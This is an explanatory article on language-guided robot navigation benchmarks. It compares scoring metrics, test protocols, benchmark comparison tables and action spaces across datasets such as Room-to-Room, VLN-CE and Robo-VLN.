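# How benchmarks for language-guided navigation differ, and what they leave untested

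## What does a language-guided navigation benchmark measure?

In language-guided navigation, a robot, or a program that steers a simulated one, follows a person's instructions in ordinary language through an unfamiliar place. It sees through a camera and moves until it signals that it has arrived. The current line of research began with *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017), which released Room-to-Room, a set of 21,567 written directions through 90 scanned buildings. Researchers still call the task vision-and-language navigation, usually shortened to VLN.

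A benchmark for such programs is a shared set of test cases and scoring formulas that every research group uses to test its own program. The program that sees and moves is called the agent, and one test run, with a start position, an instruction and a goal, is called an episode. *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (Francis, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) describes VLN alongside related tasks, in which the agent may have to move around to answer a question, pick out an object on arrival, or ask a partner for help on the way.

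### One episode, from instruction to stop

To follow one Room-to-Room instruction, the agent must go up a flight of stairs, to the right and past a bathroom, then "stop next to the bed". The agent starts with these words and a single image of the view from where it stands.

The actions available to the agent depend on the version of the task. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) gives it four: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 15 degrees, turn right 15 degrees, or stop. After each move or turn, the simulator returns a new image and the agent chooses again. A 90-degree right turn at the top of the stairs therefore takes six actions. The agent has no map, and the simulator does not report its position or heading, so it has to work out from the images which part of the instruction it has already carried out. Routes in this version take about 56 actions on average.

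The episode ends when the agent outputs "stop". If it never does, the usual protocol cuts the run off after 500 actions and counts it as a failure (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026, *Successful but Unsafe*). *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), written by a working group on navigation research, argued that an agent "must not merely stumble upon the goal" and recommended that no episode count as a success without an explicit stop signal.

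*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent as a policy π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, I), which assigns a probability to each action aₜ given the instruction I and all the observations so far, o₁…oₜ.

### The parts of a benchmark

The example contains most of what a benchmark has to specify. A benchmark needs scenes (the buildings or streets), instructions, and an action set, which is the list or range of outputs the agent can produce. For training, it provides demonstrations, which are example routes from a person or a path-planning program. The test protocol fixes where the agent starts, what information it may use and what ends the run. Finally, the benchmark needs a way to score the run.

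A dataset often contains information that its test doesn't score. Room-to-Room stores a complete route for every instruction, but its success score depends only on where the agent stops. Anderson and colleagues deliberately left the route out of the score because many of their instructions do not say which way to go.

### The scores

Write g for the goal, xₜ for the agent's position at step t, x_T for the position where it stops, and d for the shortest walkable distance between two points. Navigation error is the distance still left at the end:

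NE = d(x_T, g)

Walkable distance matters because an agent can be one metre from its target with a wall in between. But Wang and colleagues define navigation error as straight-line distance, so two papers can report different errors for the same stopping point.

Success rate (SR) is the share of the N test episodes in which the agent stops close enough, usually within 3 m:

SR = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ, where Sᵢ = 1 if NEᵢ ≤ 3 m, and 0 otherwise

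The 3 m threshold comes from Room-to-Room, where the agent moves between camera positions that are 2.25 m apart on average, so it allows an error of roughly one position. Benchmarks with free movement kept the threshold even though they don't have these camera positions. The working group's default was much stricter, at twice the width of the agent's body, or 0.4 m for the agent in the group's standard indoor scenarios.

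Oracle success asks whether the agent was ever close enough, at any step:

OSR = (1/N) Σ Oᵢ, where Oᵢ = 1 if the smallest d(xₜ, g) in the episode is ≤ 3 m, and 0 otherwise

Success weighted by path length (SPL) is the working group's own proposal, and it takes marks off for detours. With ℓᵢ as the shortest distance from start to goal and Lᵢ as the distance the agent actually covered:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(Lᵢ, ℓᵢ)

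If the shortest path to the bed is 10 m, and the agent walks 12.5 m and stops 2 m from the goal, its navigation error is 2 m, the episode is a success, and its SPL is 10/12.5 = 0.8. If the agent instead walks past the bed and stops 3.4 m away, it misses the 3 m success threshold by 40 cm, so success and SPL both drop to 0. Oracle success stays at 1 because the agent came within 3 m of the bed along the way.

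A wide gap between the two success figures therefore suggests that an agent has trouble stopping in the right place. In buildings it had been trained in, the first Room-to-Room agent stopped within 3 m of the goal in 38.6% of episodes but came that close at some point in 52.9%. People who did the same task on the test set scored 86.4% and 90.2%.

SPL (success weighted by path length) combines success and path efficiency into one number. An agent that takes the shortest route half the time and fails otherwise scores 0.5, and so does an agent that always arrives but walks twice as far as necessary.

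Neither SR nor SPL compares the route with the one in the instruction. If a person asks a robot to go round by the hallway and it cuts through the bedroom instead, both scores can be perfect. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, proposed a score for this, normalized dynamic time warping or nDTW. Take the reference route as a list of points R and the agent's route as a list Q. Pair the points in order, first with first and last with last, letting a point serve in several pairs where needed, and find the pairing with the smallest total distance. That total is DTW(R, Q), and with |R| for the number of reference points:

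nDTW = exp( −DTW(R, Q) / (|R| · 3 m) )

An agent that copies a five-point route exactly has an nDTW of 1. If it stays 1 m to the side throughout, the distances total 5 m and nDTW is exp(−5/15), or about 0.72. At 3 m to the side, nDTW is about 0.37. Multiplying nDTW by Sᵢ gives SDTW, which is zero for every failed episode.

Ilharco and colleagues describe nDTW as insensitive to point density. This holds when both routes become denser together. But if the agent's route has fifty points and the reference still has five, the same 1 m offset adds up to at least 50 m and the score falls below 0.04. Comparing results therefore requires similar point spacing on the two routes.

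In a test of nDTW against human judgement, nine people ranked simulated paths on random grids. nDTW agreed with them better than its closest rival did in 162 cases and worse in 46. But the raters were asked which path they would prefer after telling a robot to take a particular one, a question that already assumes the speaker cares about the route. Stronger evidence comes from two agents trained with different rewards and tested on long, winding routes. Their success rates were almost equal, 28.7% and 28.5%, but nDTW was 26.9% for the agent rewarded for getting closer to the goal and 30.4% for the one rewarded for staying on the route.

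### What the scores leave out

None of these formulas has a term for collisions. Pham and colleagues reran six published agents on the continuous version of Room-to-Room and found contact with an obstacle in 38.5% to 56.8% of successful episodes. They counted a contact whenever the simulator had to shorten a forward step, which does not measure how hard a real robot would have hit the obstacle. The simulator's usual setting lets an agent slide along a wall after hitting it. When they turned sliding off, so that a blocked step left the agent where it was, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Falls cannot occur in a simulator that gives the agent no physical body.

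The score also leaves out time. The agent in the worked example could spin in place for a minute and still score 0.8, because turning adds nothing to the path length. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) proposes comparing the agent's completion time with that of the fastest path the robot's dynamics allow.

The usual success rule also ignores what the agent sees when it stops. *From Region Arrival to Instance-Level Grounding in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a task in which the agent has to find a particular object. One agent had a success rate of 34.67% under the 3 m rule, but stopped within 0.1 m of the positions around the object in only 6.32% of episodes. A tolerance thirty times tighter would be expected to lower the score, so the visibility result is more informative. The object was visible, filling at least 1% of the camera frame,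 in only 11.31% of episodes. An agent can therefore pass the 3 m rule without having the object in view.

Success rate also doesn't measure how much an agent talks. Two agents that stop at the same place get the same success rate, even if one asked its human partner a single question and the other asked twenty. *DialNav* (2025), a benchmark in which a navigator talks to a remote guide, evaluates the dialogue as well as the navigation.

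The working group had already suggested in 2018 that papers report contact with obstacles, time and energy as additions to SPL, but not all later work does so. For its instruction-following test, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for controlling robots, gives success rate, oracle success, SPL and navigation error under the 3 m rule.

### Seen and unseen places

An agent can do well by memorising the buildings it trained in. To detect this, benchmarks divide their test episodes into a seen split, with new instructions in training buildings, and an unseen split, in buildings absent from training. Room-to-Room uses 61 buildings for training and the seen split, 11 for unseen validation and 18 for the final test.

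In the first results, the best trained agent reached 38.6% in seen buildings and 21.8% in unseen ones, where an agent that picked a random direction and walked on got 16.3%. Most of what the trained agent had learned was about particular houses. According to Wang and colleagues, by 2026 the best methods scored above 85% in idealized simulations of unseen environments, about what people scored in the original study.

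A test in "unseen" places supports a stronger claim when it covers more new places. *DOROTHIE* (Ma, VanDerPloeg and colleagues, 2022) splits simulated car journeys by town, with three towns seen and one unseen, so its unseen test consists of 15 sessions in a single town. The strength of the claim also depends on whether the agent could look around before the episode began, and the working group asked researchers to measure and report any such exposure.

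### Teacher-forced and closed-loop tests

All the scores above require the agent to move. A teacher-forced test does not, and it takes fewer resources to run. The agent receives the images from a recorded route, predicts the next action, and is scored on whether its prediction matches the recording. It then receives the next recorded images, whatever it predicted. In a closed-loop test, the agent's own action determines what it sees next, so one wrong turn can put it in a room that the instruction never mentions.

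Xian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PGN*, ran the first kind of test on 500 held-out routes, and their agent matched 62.29% of the recorded actions. They note that this figure does not show whether the agent can recover from a mistake, stop near the goal or take an efficient path. It also cannot be converted into a success rate. An agent that steps forward and then turns, when the recording has the turn first, gets two actions wrong but may still reach the goal. Another can match every action except the final "stop" and fail.

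Evidence from self-driving cars supports this. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared tests on recorded data with actual driving performance and found that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently. They also found that tests on recorded data predict driving performance much better when the recordings and error measure are chosen carefully. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) reports a newer example from navigation, in which the agents' stored images of earlier views were blurred. One agent, CorrectNav, changed its predicted actions substantially along the recorded route, yet its performance dropped the least when it had to navigate for itself. AwareVLN changed its predictions less, but its performance dropped more.

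Teacher-forcing is also a training method, and it has the same weakness there, because an agent trained only on correct histories never practises recovering from mistakes. On Room-to-Room, such an agent had a success rate of 27.1% in seen buildings, while an otherwise identical agent that followed its own choices during training reached 38.6%.

### Where benchmarks differ

Ma and colleagues compared benchmarks feature by feature, and *Vision-and-Language Navigation Today and Tomorrow* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) did the same with a longer list. Six of the features they compared matter most here.

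- Environment: the agent may move among 360-degree photographs, through a simulated space where it can stand anywhere walkable, or in a real place.
- Action space: it may jump from one camera position to the next, take steps of fixed size, or output continuous values such as speed and steering angle.
- Instruction type: the words may describe the route step by step or only name the goal.
- Data source: people or templates may supply the language, and people or path planners the example routes.
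- Dialogue form: there may be no conversation, a restricted one in which the agent can only ask for help, or a free-form one in which both sides can also propose, explain and object.
- Replanning: the goal or the route may change during the episode, for instance when a road closes or the passenger wants to go somewhere else.

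## What does a side-by-side table of the benchmarks show, and how far can it be trusted?

Ma and colleagues' table compares 19 benchmarks on 15 features. It appears in the paper that introduced one of the 19, their own Situated Dialogue Navigation (SDN), in which a person talks to a simulated car.

### The columns

Eight of the 15 columns cover the six features already listed. Environment takes two of them, one for its kind (simulated, panoramic or physical) and one for whether it is continuous, and data source also takes two. An appendix to the paper defines the other seven columns:

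- Place: whether the task is set indoors or outdoors.
- Turns of communication: whether person and agent communicate once or several times during a task.
- Control granularity: "high" if the agent picks from a list of actions and "low" if it outputs continuous control signals.
- Modalities: whether the agent receives text, images, a map or speech.
- Adaptation, navigation and manipulation (three columns): whether the human's words can ask for a change of manner with the plan left as it is, such as driving slowly in fog; for ordinary movement; or for the handling of objects.

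The 19 benchmarks differ a good deal in what the agent is. In *TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021), pairs of people chat by text while one of them does household chores in simulated rooms. In *The RobotSlang Benchmark* (Banerjee, Thomason and Corso), one person drives a small rover through a maze, following another person's typed directions. Robo-VLN, from *Hierarchical Cross-Modal Agent for Robotics Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Irshad, Ma and Kira, 2021), reuses the Room-to-Room directions but has the agent set its own speed and rate of turn. VLN-CE is the version of Room-to-Room with 0.25 m steps. CVDN (Cooperative Vision-and-Dialog Navigation) contains conversations between a person finding the way through photographed houses and another who knows it.

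These are the main columns of the table, with the abbreviations written out:

| Benchmark | Place | Environment | Communication | Language from | Demonstrations from | Replanning | Action space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN | outdoors | simulated | free-form dialogue | people | people | yes | discrete and continuous |
| CDNLI | outdoors | simulated | instructions only | people and templates | planner | no | discrete and continuous |
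| LCSD | outdoors | simulated | instructions only | people | planner | no | discrete |
| Talk the Walk | outdoors | panoramic | free-form dialogue | people | people | no | discrete |
| Talk2Nav | outdoors | panoramic | instructions only | people | planner | no | discrete |
| TouchDown | outdoors | panoramic | instructions only | people | planner | no | discrete |
| Street Nav | outdoors | panoramic | instructions only | templates | planner | no | discrete |
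| Map2Seq | outdoors | panoramic | instructions only | people | planner | no | discrete |
| RUN | outdoors | panoramic | instructions only | people | people | no | discrete |
| TEACh | indoors | simulated | free-form dialogue | people | people | no | discrete |
| DialFRED | indoors | simulated | restricted dialogue | people and templates | planner | no | discrete |
| ALFRED | indoors | simulated | instructions only | people | planner | no | discrete |
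| HANNA | indoors | panoramic | instructions only | people | planner | no | discrete |
| RobotSlang | indoors | physical | free-form dialogue | people | planner | no | discrete |
| Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk | indoors | physical | restricted dialogue | people | planner | no | discrete |
| Robo-VLN | indoors | panoramic | instructions only | people | planner | no | continuous |
| VLN-CE | indoors | panoramic | instructions only | people | planner | no | discrete |
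| CVDN | indoors | panoramic | restricted dialogue | people | people | no | discrete |
| Room-to-Room | indoors | panoramic | instructions only | people | planner | no | discrete |

### The counts

Eleven of the benchmarks are panoramic, six are simulated and two are physical. Twelve have instructions only, three have restricted dialogue and four have free-form dialogue. People supplied at least some of the language in 18, but a planner supplied the demonstrations in 14. Only SDN includes replanning.

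Three of the 19 benchmarks have a continuous action space: SDN, CDNLI (a driving benchmark) and Robo-VLN. Ten have a continuous environment. In the other seven of those ten, the agent can in principle stand anywhere but gets there by set moves. The control granularity column marks the same three benchmarks as the action space column, so the two columns hold the same information for these 19.

SDN is the only one of the 19 benchmarks with both free-form dialogue and continuous actions. But only four have free-form dialogue and only three have continuous actions, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.6 benchmarks (4 × 3 / 19). The table therefore gives no reason to think that the two features are especially hard to combine.

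### Cells that do not fit the original papers

Some of the counts change when the cells are compared with the papers behind them.

The table lists VLN-CE and Robo-VLN as both panoramic and continuous. These labels seem to conflict under the table's own definition, because a photograph taken at a fixed position cannot show the view from half a metre further on. For Robo-VLN, Irshad and colleagues put a model of a wheeled robot inside a 3D reconstruction of a house, compute where its motion takes it, and render the view from that point. VLN-CE runs in Habitat, which renders views in the same way. "Panoramic" describes the photographs used to make the reconstructions, but not the environment in which the agent moves. Moving both benchmarks to "simulated" gives nine panoramic, eight simulated and two physical benchmarks, and the nine panoramic ones are exactly the nine with a discrete environment.

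In the RobotSlang row, Ma and colleagues credit the demonstrations to a planner, although a person drove the rover. Banerjee and colleagues recorded over 1,000 minutes of camera images and driving commands from the real vehicle. For training, however, they replaced each driven route with the shortest path from the rover's starting position to the object it had to reach. "Planner" is therefore correct only for the routes a model learns from.

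Other cells in the same row refer to other stages of the work. "Physical" describes where people made the recordings. "Discrete" describes the navigation test, which took place in a simplified copy of the maze. The agent moves in steps of 0.07 m and turns in steps of 45 degrees. Instead of a camera image, it receives the colour and distance of the wall along 13 lines of sight. Banerjee and colleagues had meant to try the trained agent on the rover, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented it. Their abstract can be read as reporting such a trial, but their section on limitations rules it out. Taken at face value, the row can wrongly suggest that the agent navigated on a real robot.

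SDN has the opposite problem to RobotSlang, where a person steered but the table lists a planner. Ma and colleagues list SDN's demonstrations as human, although a program did the steering. In their pilot studies, direct driving produced poor routes and overloaded the driver, so the person playing the car instead chose manoeuvres from a menu, such as turning at a junction. Both entries are defensible, since the people in SDN chose the route, but the column doesn't measure the same thing in the two rows.

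The communication column also has borderline cases. In HANNA the agent decides when it needs help, which the *DialNav* paper describes as asking for help without a question. Ma and colleagues classify HANNA as instructions only. Counting a bare request for help as restricted dialogue would change the totals from 12, 3 and 4 to 11, 4 and 4.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "free-form". Ma and colleagues use it to describe what the partners may say, while Padmakumar and colleagues use it as the opposite of taking turns. Talk the Walk, where one person guides another through photographed city streets, is free-form in the 2022 table, but Banerjee and colleagues list it among the studies that forced strict turn-taking. Both descriptions can be correct if the partners could choose their words but had to take turns. If "free-form" is defined by timing, only three of the 19 are free-form.

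The single "yes" under replanning also depends on a definition. In about a quarter of the RobotSlang conversations that Banerjee and colleagues analysed, the partners made a mistake and repaired it, which can mean going back and taking another route, though the task and the maze stay the same. Ma and colleagues use "replanning" only for changes that come from outside, and by that definition their count of one is correct.

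### A second table, four years later

The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues has a larger table of 41 datasets, 16 of which are also in the 2022 table. Each dataset gets one label for task type and one for action type, and the two tables conflict in several places.

Ma and colleagues correctly classify RobotSlang as indoors, whereas the 2026 table lists it as outdoors. In the original paper, the rover drove through a 2.5 by 2 metre maze on a tabletop, while the driver and the guide sat in different rooms.

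The 2026 table labels Talk2Nav and LCSD as dialogue, while the 2022 table lists both as a single turn of instructions. The evidence favours the earlier label for Talk2Nav. Ma and colleagues name it as an example of simple instruction following, and the original paper's title describes it as long-range vision-and-language navigation. Wang and colleagues' remarks on it mention long routes, attention and spatial memory, but no conversation partner. LCSD, a driving benchmark, is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues describe it as "cooperative scene description", which might involve two speakers, but the original paper's title refers to language-conditioned driving. "Instructions only" seems the better label, although neither table gives enough detail to be sure.

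The single label also leaves out other features of a dataset. The 2026 table labels SDN "driving navigation", although it contains thousands of spoken utterances, so a reader who searched the table for dialogue would find ten datasets, including the two doubtful ones, but would miss SDN.

The 2026 table is of little help on continuous control. Wang and colleagues label the actions in both VLN-CE and Robo-VLN "low-level", although a VLN-CE agent moves in steps of 0.25 m and a Robo-VLN agent sets its speed. Ma and colleagues call the control "high" in VLN-CE and both "high" and "low" in Robo-VLN. Irshad and colleagues and Francis and colleagues also separate the two benchmarks, classing VLN-CE as discrete and Robo-VLN as continuous.

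### Tables in other benchmark papers

Researchers who release a benchmark usually include a table to show what it adds, and they choose the columns for that purpose. For example, SDN appears as the only benchmark with both features.

Padmakumar and colleagues compare TEACh with seven other datasets in a table. Its columns record whether the agent handles objects, whether it changes them (by slicing bread, for instance), whether there is conversation and whether it is free-form, the number of sessions, and who supplied the demonstrations. TEACh is the only dataset with a favourable entry in every column. There is no column for the action space, where TEACh's entry would be fixed steps. The table also omits Talk the Walk and RobotSlang, the other two early datasets that Ma and colleagues count as free-form. TEACh's size is uncertain, since the table lists 3,215 sessions and the text 3,047.

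The table in the *DialNav* paper compares five tasks on five skills: moving, deciding when to ask, wording the question, working out where the navigator is, and answering. A sixth column records whether the guide already knows the navigator's position. DialNav is the only task in the table with all five skills, and the only one with a remote guide, who doesn't know that position. The paper also mentions two earlier benchmarks with remote guides, Talk the Walk and RobotSlang, but the table omits them because it covers only photorealistic environments. This is a fair reason to exclude RobotSlang, which uses a tabletop maze. It is a weaker reason to exclude Talk the Walk, which Banerjee and colleagues list as photorealistic, though its guide had only a simplified grid map.

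*VL-LN Bench* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a task in which the agent must find one particular object in a house, such as a certain chair among many, and may ask questions on the way. Its table compares four benchmarks by size, whether a scene is a room or a whole house, whether a program can answer the agent, and which of three kinds of question it can answer. Only VL-LN has whole-house scenes and a program that can answer all three kinds. The table omits DialNav, which was published three months earlier. The caption limits the table to searches for a particular object, but the table includes CVDN, where the goal is a region of a house. The agent in VL-LN moves in fixed steps of 0.25 m, and again no column records this. The table does have a useful column showing that people wrote CVDN's dialogues, while a language model and a set of rules produced VL-LN's.

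The two remaining papers fit the pattern. Irshad and colleagues compare Robo-VLN with five earlier settings on action space and realism, and only Robo-VLN has a continuous action space. Their table has no column for dialogue. Banerjee and colleagues include columns for using a physical robot, asking questions and finding the robot's position, and only RobotSlang has all three. Their table has no column for the size of the environment.

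Ma and colleagues have the widest table, and it includes features on which SDN has no advantage, such as manipulation. But it has no column for the amount of data. SDN has 183 sessions, compared with more than 3,000 in TEACh.

### Recorded and scored

Two of these tables describe CVDN differently, and both are correct. The *DialNav* paper lists it as having an omniscient guide, one who knows exactly where the navigator is, while the VL-LN paper lists it as having no "oracle", the usual word for a partner with full knowledge. When people recorded the CVDN dialogues, a human guide could see where the navigator was and answered on that basis. An agent taking the test has nobody to answer it, and instead gets the recorded conversation as text and has to move accordingly.

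One cell about CVDN's guide therefore describes how the dialogues were recorded, and the other describes the test. None of these tables has separate columns for the two. The table in the *DialNav* paper marks CVDN as including question and answer writing, but the paper's text lists CVDN among the benchmarks that evaluate only task execution.

The gap between recording and test is wide in several benchmarks:

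| Benchmark | What people did in the recordings | What the agent does in the test | What the test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDN | asked and answered questions while one of them moved | moves after reading a recorded conversation | movement |
| RobotSlang | drove a real rover and chatted at will | moves in fixed steps through a simulated maze, after reading the recorded chat | distance from the target object |
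| TEACh | chatted freely and did household chores | in two tests, acts on the recorded chat; in a third, two programs talk to each other | whether the objects end up in the right state |
| SDN | spoke, chose manoeuvres and adapted to surprises | predicts the next step from the recorded history | match with the recorded manoeuvre and type of utterance |

A benchmark can include a live conversation without scoring it, as the third TEACh test does. One program knows the task and has to explain it to another, which has to carry it out. Padmakumar and colleagues score the episode by the state of the kitchen at the end. If the mug is clean and full of coffee, the episode succeeds, however clumsy the conversation was. This is reasonable for a household robot, since its job is to get the task done, but it means that two pairs of programs with very different conversations can get the same score.

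Training can fall on either side of this divide, and this matters for RobotSlang. Its recordings contain human driving, its training routes come from a planner, and its test measures where a simulated agent stops. A table would need three entries instead of one to describe it properly.

The SDN row matters most for the question of continuous control and dialogue together, because it is the only one in the 2022 table with both. The recordings include free-form speech and 18.7 hours of throttle, steering and brake data, but the test uses neither directly. The test is teacher-forced, and at each decision point the model predicts the next manoeuvre and an angle for the turn, which counts as correct if it is within 15 degrees. The angle can take any value, but it only indicates which way to go, and a planner is assumed to do the driving. For dialogue, the model predicts a category, such as a question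 or an acknowledgement, and a few details, such as the street it concerns, but doesn't have to produce a sentence. The model also doesn't decide when to speak or act, because the recording fixes those moments.

Ma and colleagues state these limits in their paper and explain that if the model could drive freely, the surprises and replies recorded later in the session would no longer make sense. But if their table labeled benchmarks by how models are tested, SDN would change from "discrete and continuous" to "discrete", and the table would lose its only row that combines free-form dialogue with continuous actions. Robo-VLN would keep its "continuous" label, because its agent outputs speeds and must continue from wherever they take it.

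## What does the agent control: a node, a step or a velocity?

SDN and Robo-VLN both count as "continuous" in Ma and colleagues' table, yet only the Robo-VLN agent has to live with its own driving. The label leaves out what the agent sends to the simulator at each step, and how much of the work the simulator then does. Four kinds of output are in use:

| Output | Example | What the simulator or a controller does | Average outputs per route |
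|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring camera position | Room-to-Room | lists the reachable positions, moves the agent there without fail, reports its exact position and heading | about 5 |
| A fixed step | VLN-CE | carries out the step exactly unless something is in the way | 56 |
| A waypoint (an angle and a distance) | several agents for VLN-CE | turns and moves the agent to the chosen point | depends on the method |
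| A forward speed and a rate of turn | Robo-VLN | calculates where the robot ends up | 326 |

Routes in Room-to-Room average 10 m, so one output covers about 2 m in Room-to-Room, 18 cm in VLN-CE (counting turns) and 3 cm in Robo-VLN. An agent that chose correctly 95% of the time and could never recover from a mistake would complete 77% of the five-step routes, 6% of the 56-step routes and almost none of the 326-step routes. Real agents recover from many mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the difference, but it shows why the same instruction becomes harder to learn to follow as the outputs get smaller.

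### Choosing a neighbouring camera position

Room-to-Room runs in the Matterport3D Simulator, which Anderson and colleagues built from 10,800 panoramas of 90 buildings. The agent has a position v, which must be one of the camera positions, as well as a heading and a camera tilt. At each step the simulator returns the view in that direction and a set W of positions where the agent may go next:

W = {v} ∪ {u : u is connected to v in the navigation graph and lies within the current field of view}

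The agent picks one member of W and sets how far to turn and tilt the camera. If it picks v, it stays put and only looks around. A move always succeeds, and nothing happens on the way, because the simulator replaces one panorama with the next.

Anderson and colleagues decided which positions connect by tracing straight lines between them through a 3D model of each building and looking for obstacles. They deleted connections longer than 5 m, then checked every graph by hand because the 3D models often lack windows and mirrors. The graphs have 117 positions per building on average, each with about four connections.

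The gaps in the 3D models are also why they used photographs, which are more realistic but restrict the agent to fixed positions. They thought this restriction was minor, since a real robot need not reconsider its route with every new camera frame. They also pointed out that agents in simulators with free movement mostly chose from a fixed set of actions anyway, which is still true of most agents for VLN-CE.

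Their own agent had six outputs: turn left or right, tilt up or down (30 degrees each), go forward, and stop. "Forward" meant the reachable position nearest the centre of the view. Nearly all later agents for Room-to-Room see the full panorama instead, with one image for each neighbouring position. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments*, describe the choice that remains as matching words to pictures. If s is a vector that sums up the agent's memory, the relevant words and the current view, and fᵢ describes the image facing neighbour i, the agent goes to i with probability

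pᵢ = exp(sᵀW fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵀW fⱼ)

where W is here a matrix of learned weights. An agent of this kind never has to work out whether a wall is in the way, because the simulator offers no image for a blocked direction.

### Fixed steps in a continuous space

Krantz and colleagues built VLN-CE to remove three kinds of help that the graph gives an agent: known connections, faultless travel between positions, and exact knowledge of its location. Because of the known connections, even an "unseen" building is partly known to the agent, which receives a network of the building's walkable connections. Krantz and colleagues call it an open question how a real robot would acquire such a network.

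In VLN-CE the agent is a cylinder 1.5 m tall and 0.2 m wide, with one forward-facing camera that records colour and depth over 90 degrees. The simulator, Habitat, checks for collisions, so the agent can get stuck on furniture, which cannot happen on the graph. The agent also gets worse views. The people who took the panoramas tended to choose spots that overlook a room, whereas an agent that turns the wrong way may face a blank wall.

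Krantz and colleagues reused the Room-to-Room routes and instructions, so they had to match every camera position to a point on the floor. Taking the nearest point of the 3D model failed for 73% of positions, often because that point was on a ceiling or on top of an object. They then searched along a line up to 2 m straight down from each camera, took the walkable point with the smallest sideways shift, and rejected any shift above 0.5 m. After corrections by hand, this worked for 98.3% of positions.

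Krantz and colleagues then ran a path planner on each route and kept the route if the planner came within 0.5 m of every point on it. They kept 77% of the routes. Of the failures, 22% contained a camera position with no usable place on the floor. The rest crossed a break in the 3D model, such as a hole in the scanned floor or a chair that somebody had moved between photographs.

Krantz and colleagues converted routes only from Room-to-Room's training and validation sets, which gave them 4,475. That is 77% of the roughly 5,800 routes in those sets (17,394 instructions at three per route) and 62% of Room-to-Room's full 7,189.

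For Robo-VLN, Irshad and colleagues cut the set again, keeping 3,177 routes, or 71% of those in VLN-CE. They dropped routes that a wheeled robot could not drive, such as those with stairs, so Robo-VLN excludes the instruction to go up a flight of stairs and stop next to the bed. VLN-CE includes stairs, although Krantz and colleagues chose its camera and actions to resemble a LoCoBot, the same small wheeled robot that Irshad and colleagues modelled. In Habitat, the agent's body is a cylinder, which climbs stairs with the same 0.25 m forward step it uses in a corridor.

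### How much the graph was worth

The best agent in the VLN-CE paper reached the goal in 32% of episodes in unseen buildings, and a simpler one did so in 20%. Walking in a random direction succeeds 16.3% of the time on the graph but succeeded in 3% of VLN-CE episodes. When Krantz and colleagues withheld the instruction from the simpler agent, it still succeeded in 17% of episodes, so most of its success came from typical route shapes, not the words. Withholding depth images instead reduced its success rate to 4%.

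Training methods that had helped on the graph gave mixed results. Having the agent estimate how much of the route it had completed and adding machine-written instructions each lowered SPL by 0.01 to 0.03 when used alone. DAgger, which lets the agent act and then labels the places it reaches with the planner's choice, raised SPL by 0.03 to 0.05. The 32% agent used all three.

Krantz and colleagues also converted their best agent's paths back to the graph, by moving each point to the nearest connected camera position, and submitted them to the Room-to-Room test. The agent's SPL was 0.21, compared with 0.38 for a graph agent of similar design. Part of this gap is an artefact. About 20% of the Room-to-Room routes do not exist in VLN-CE, so the agent could not succeed on them, and a smooth path can become a zigzag on the graph. These effects lowered SPL by about 0.10 in unseen validation buildings.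 Adding that to the test score gives roughly 0.31, which closes more than half of the gap. Graph agents still score higher, and the best had an SPL of 0.47.

Hong and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They kept the agent in the continuous space with panoramic vision and separately restored two of the graph's advantages: a list of open directions and the ability to jump to the next position.

| Given the open directions | Can jump | Success, unseen buildings | Computing time per episode |
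|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 39.3% | 0.55 s |
| yes | no | 37.7% | 1.79 s |
| no | yes | 28.3% | 0.78 s |
| no | no | 27.3% | 2.61 s |

Knowing the open directions added 10 to 11 points. Jumping added only 1 to 2, though it saved a lot of time, and in buildings from the training set it even lowered the success rate. So in this simulator, the hard part was finding out where the agent could go, and having to walk there made little difference to the score.

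The third advantage, exact position, has also been tested in PointNav, a task without language in which an agent has to reach a given coordinate. Deitke, Batra and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*, report that the 2019 winner had an SPL of 0.948. The organisers then took away the position sensor, added noise to the agent's movements and sensors, and stopped it from sliding along walls. The 2020 winner reached an SPL of only 0.21 and succeeded in 28% of episodes. The main cause was the loss of exact position, because an agent with a perfect position sensor could still succeed in 99% of episodes under the new rules. A year later, the winning entry succeeded in 96% of episodes without the sensor.

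### Waypoints

A waypoint agent chooses a nearby point, usually as a distance and an angle relative to its heading, and a separate controller moves it there. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) tested an early version on a real robot, using an agent trained on the graph and a added model that proposed waypoints to it. In an office not seen in training, the robot succeeded in 46.8% of trials when the researchers had mapped the office and drawn a graph beforehand, and in 22.5% when they had not.

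*Waypoint Models for Instruction-guided Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Krantz, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2021) examines how much freedom such an agent should have. The network first picks one of twelve directions around the agent, then adjusts the angle by up to 15 degrees and chooses a distance between 0.25 m and 4 m. Other versions limit the angle and distance to a few set values, or fix the distance at 0.25 m, which is close to the original VLN-CE actions.

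The freer versions produced simpler paths. Driving a route on a LoCoBot took an estimated 2.2 times as long with small steps and turns as with continuous movement. But the more restricted versions could score better on SPL, because small steps follow the shortest path more closely and SPL doesn't measure time. The time estimates are based on measurements of the robot, and the paper assumes that every movement is exact.

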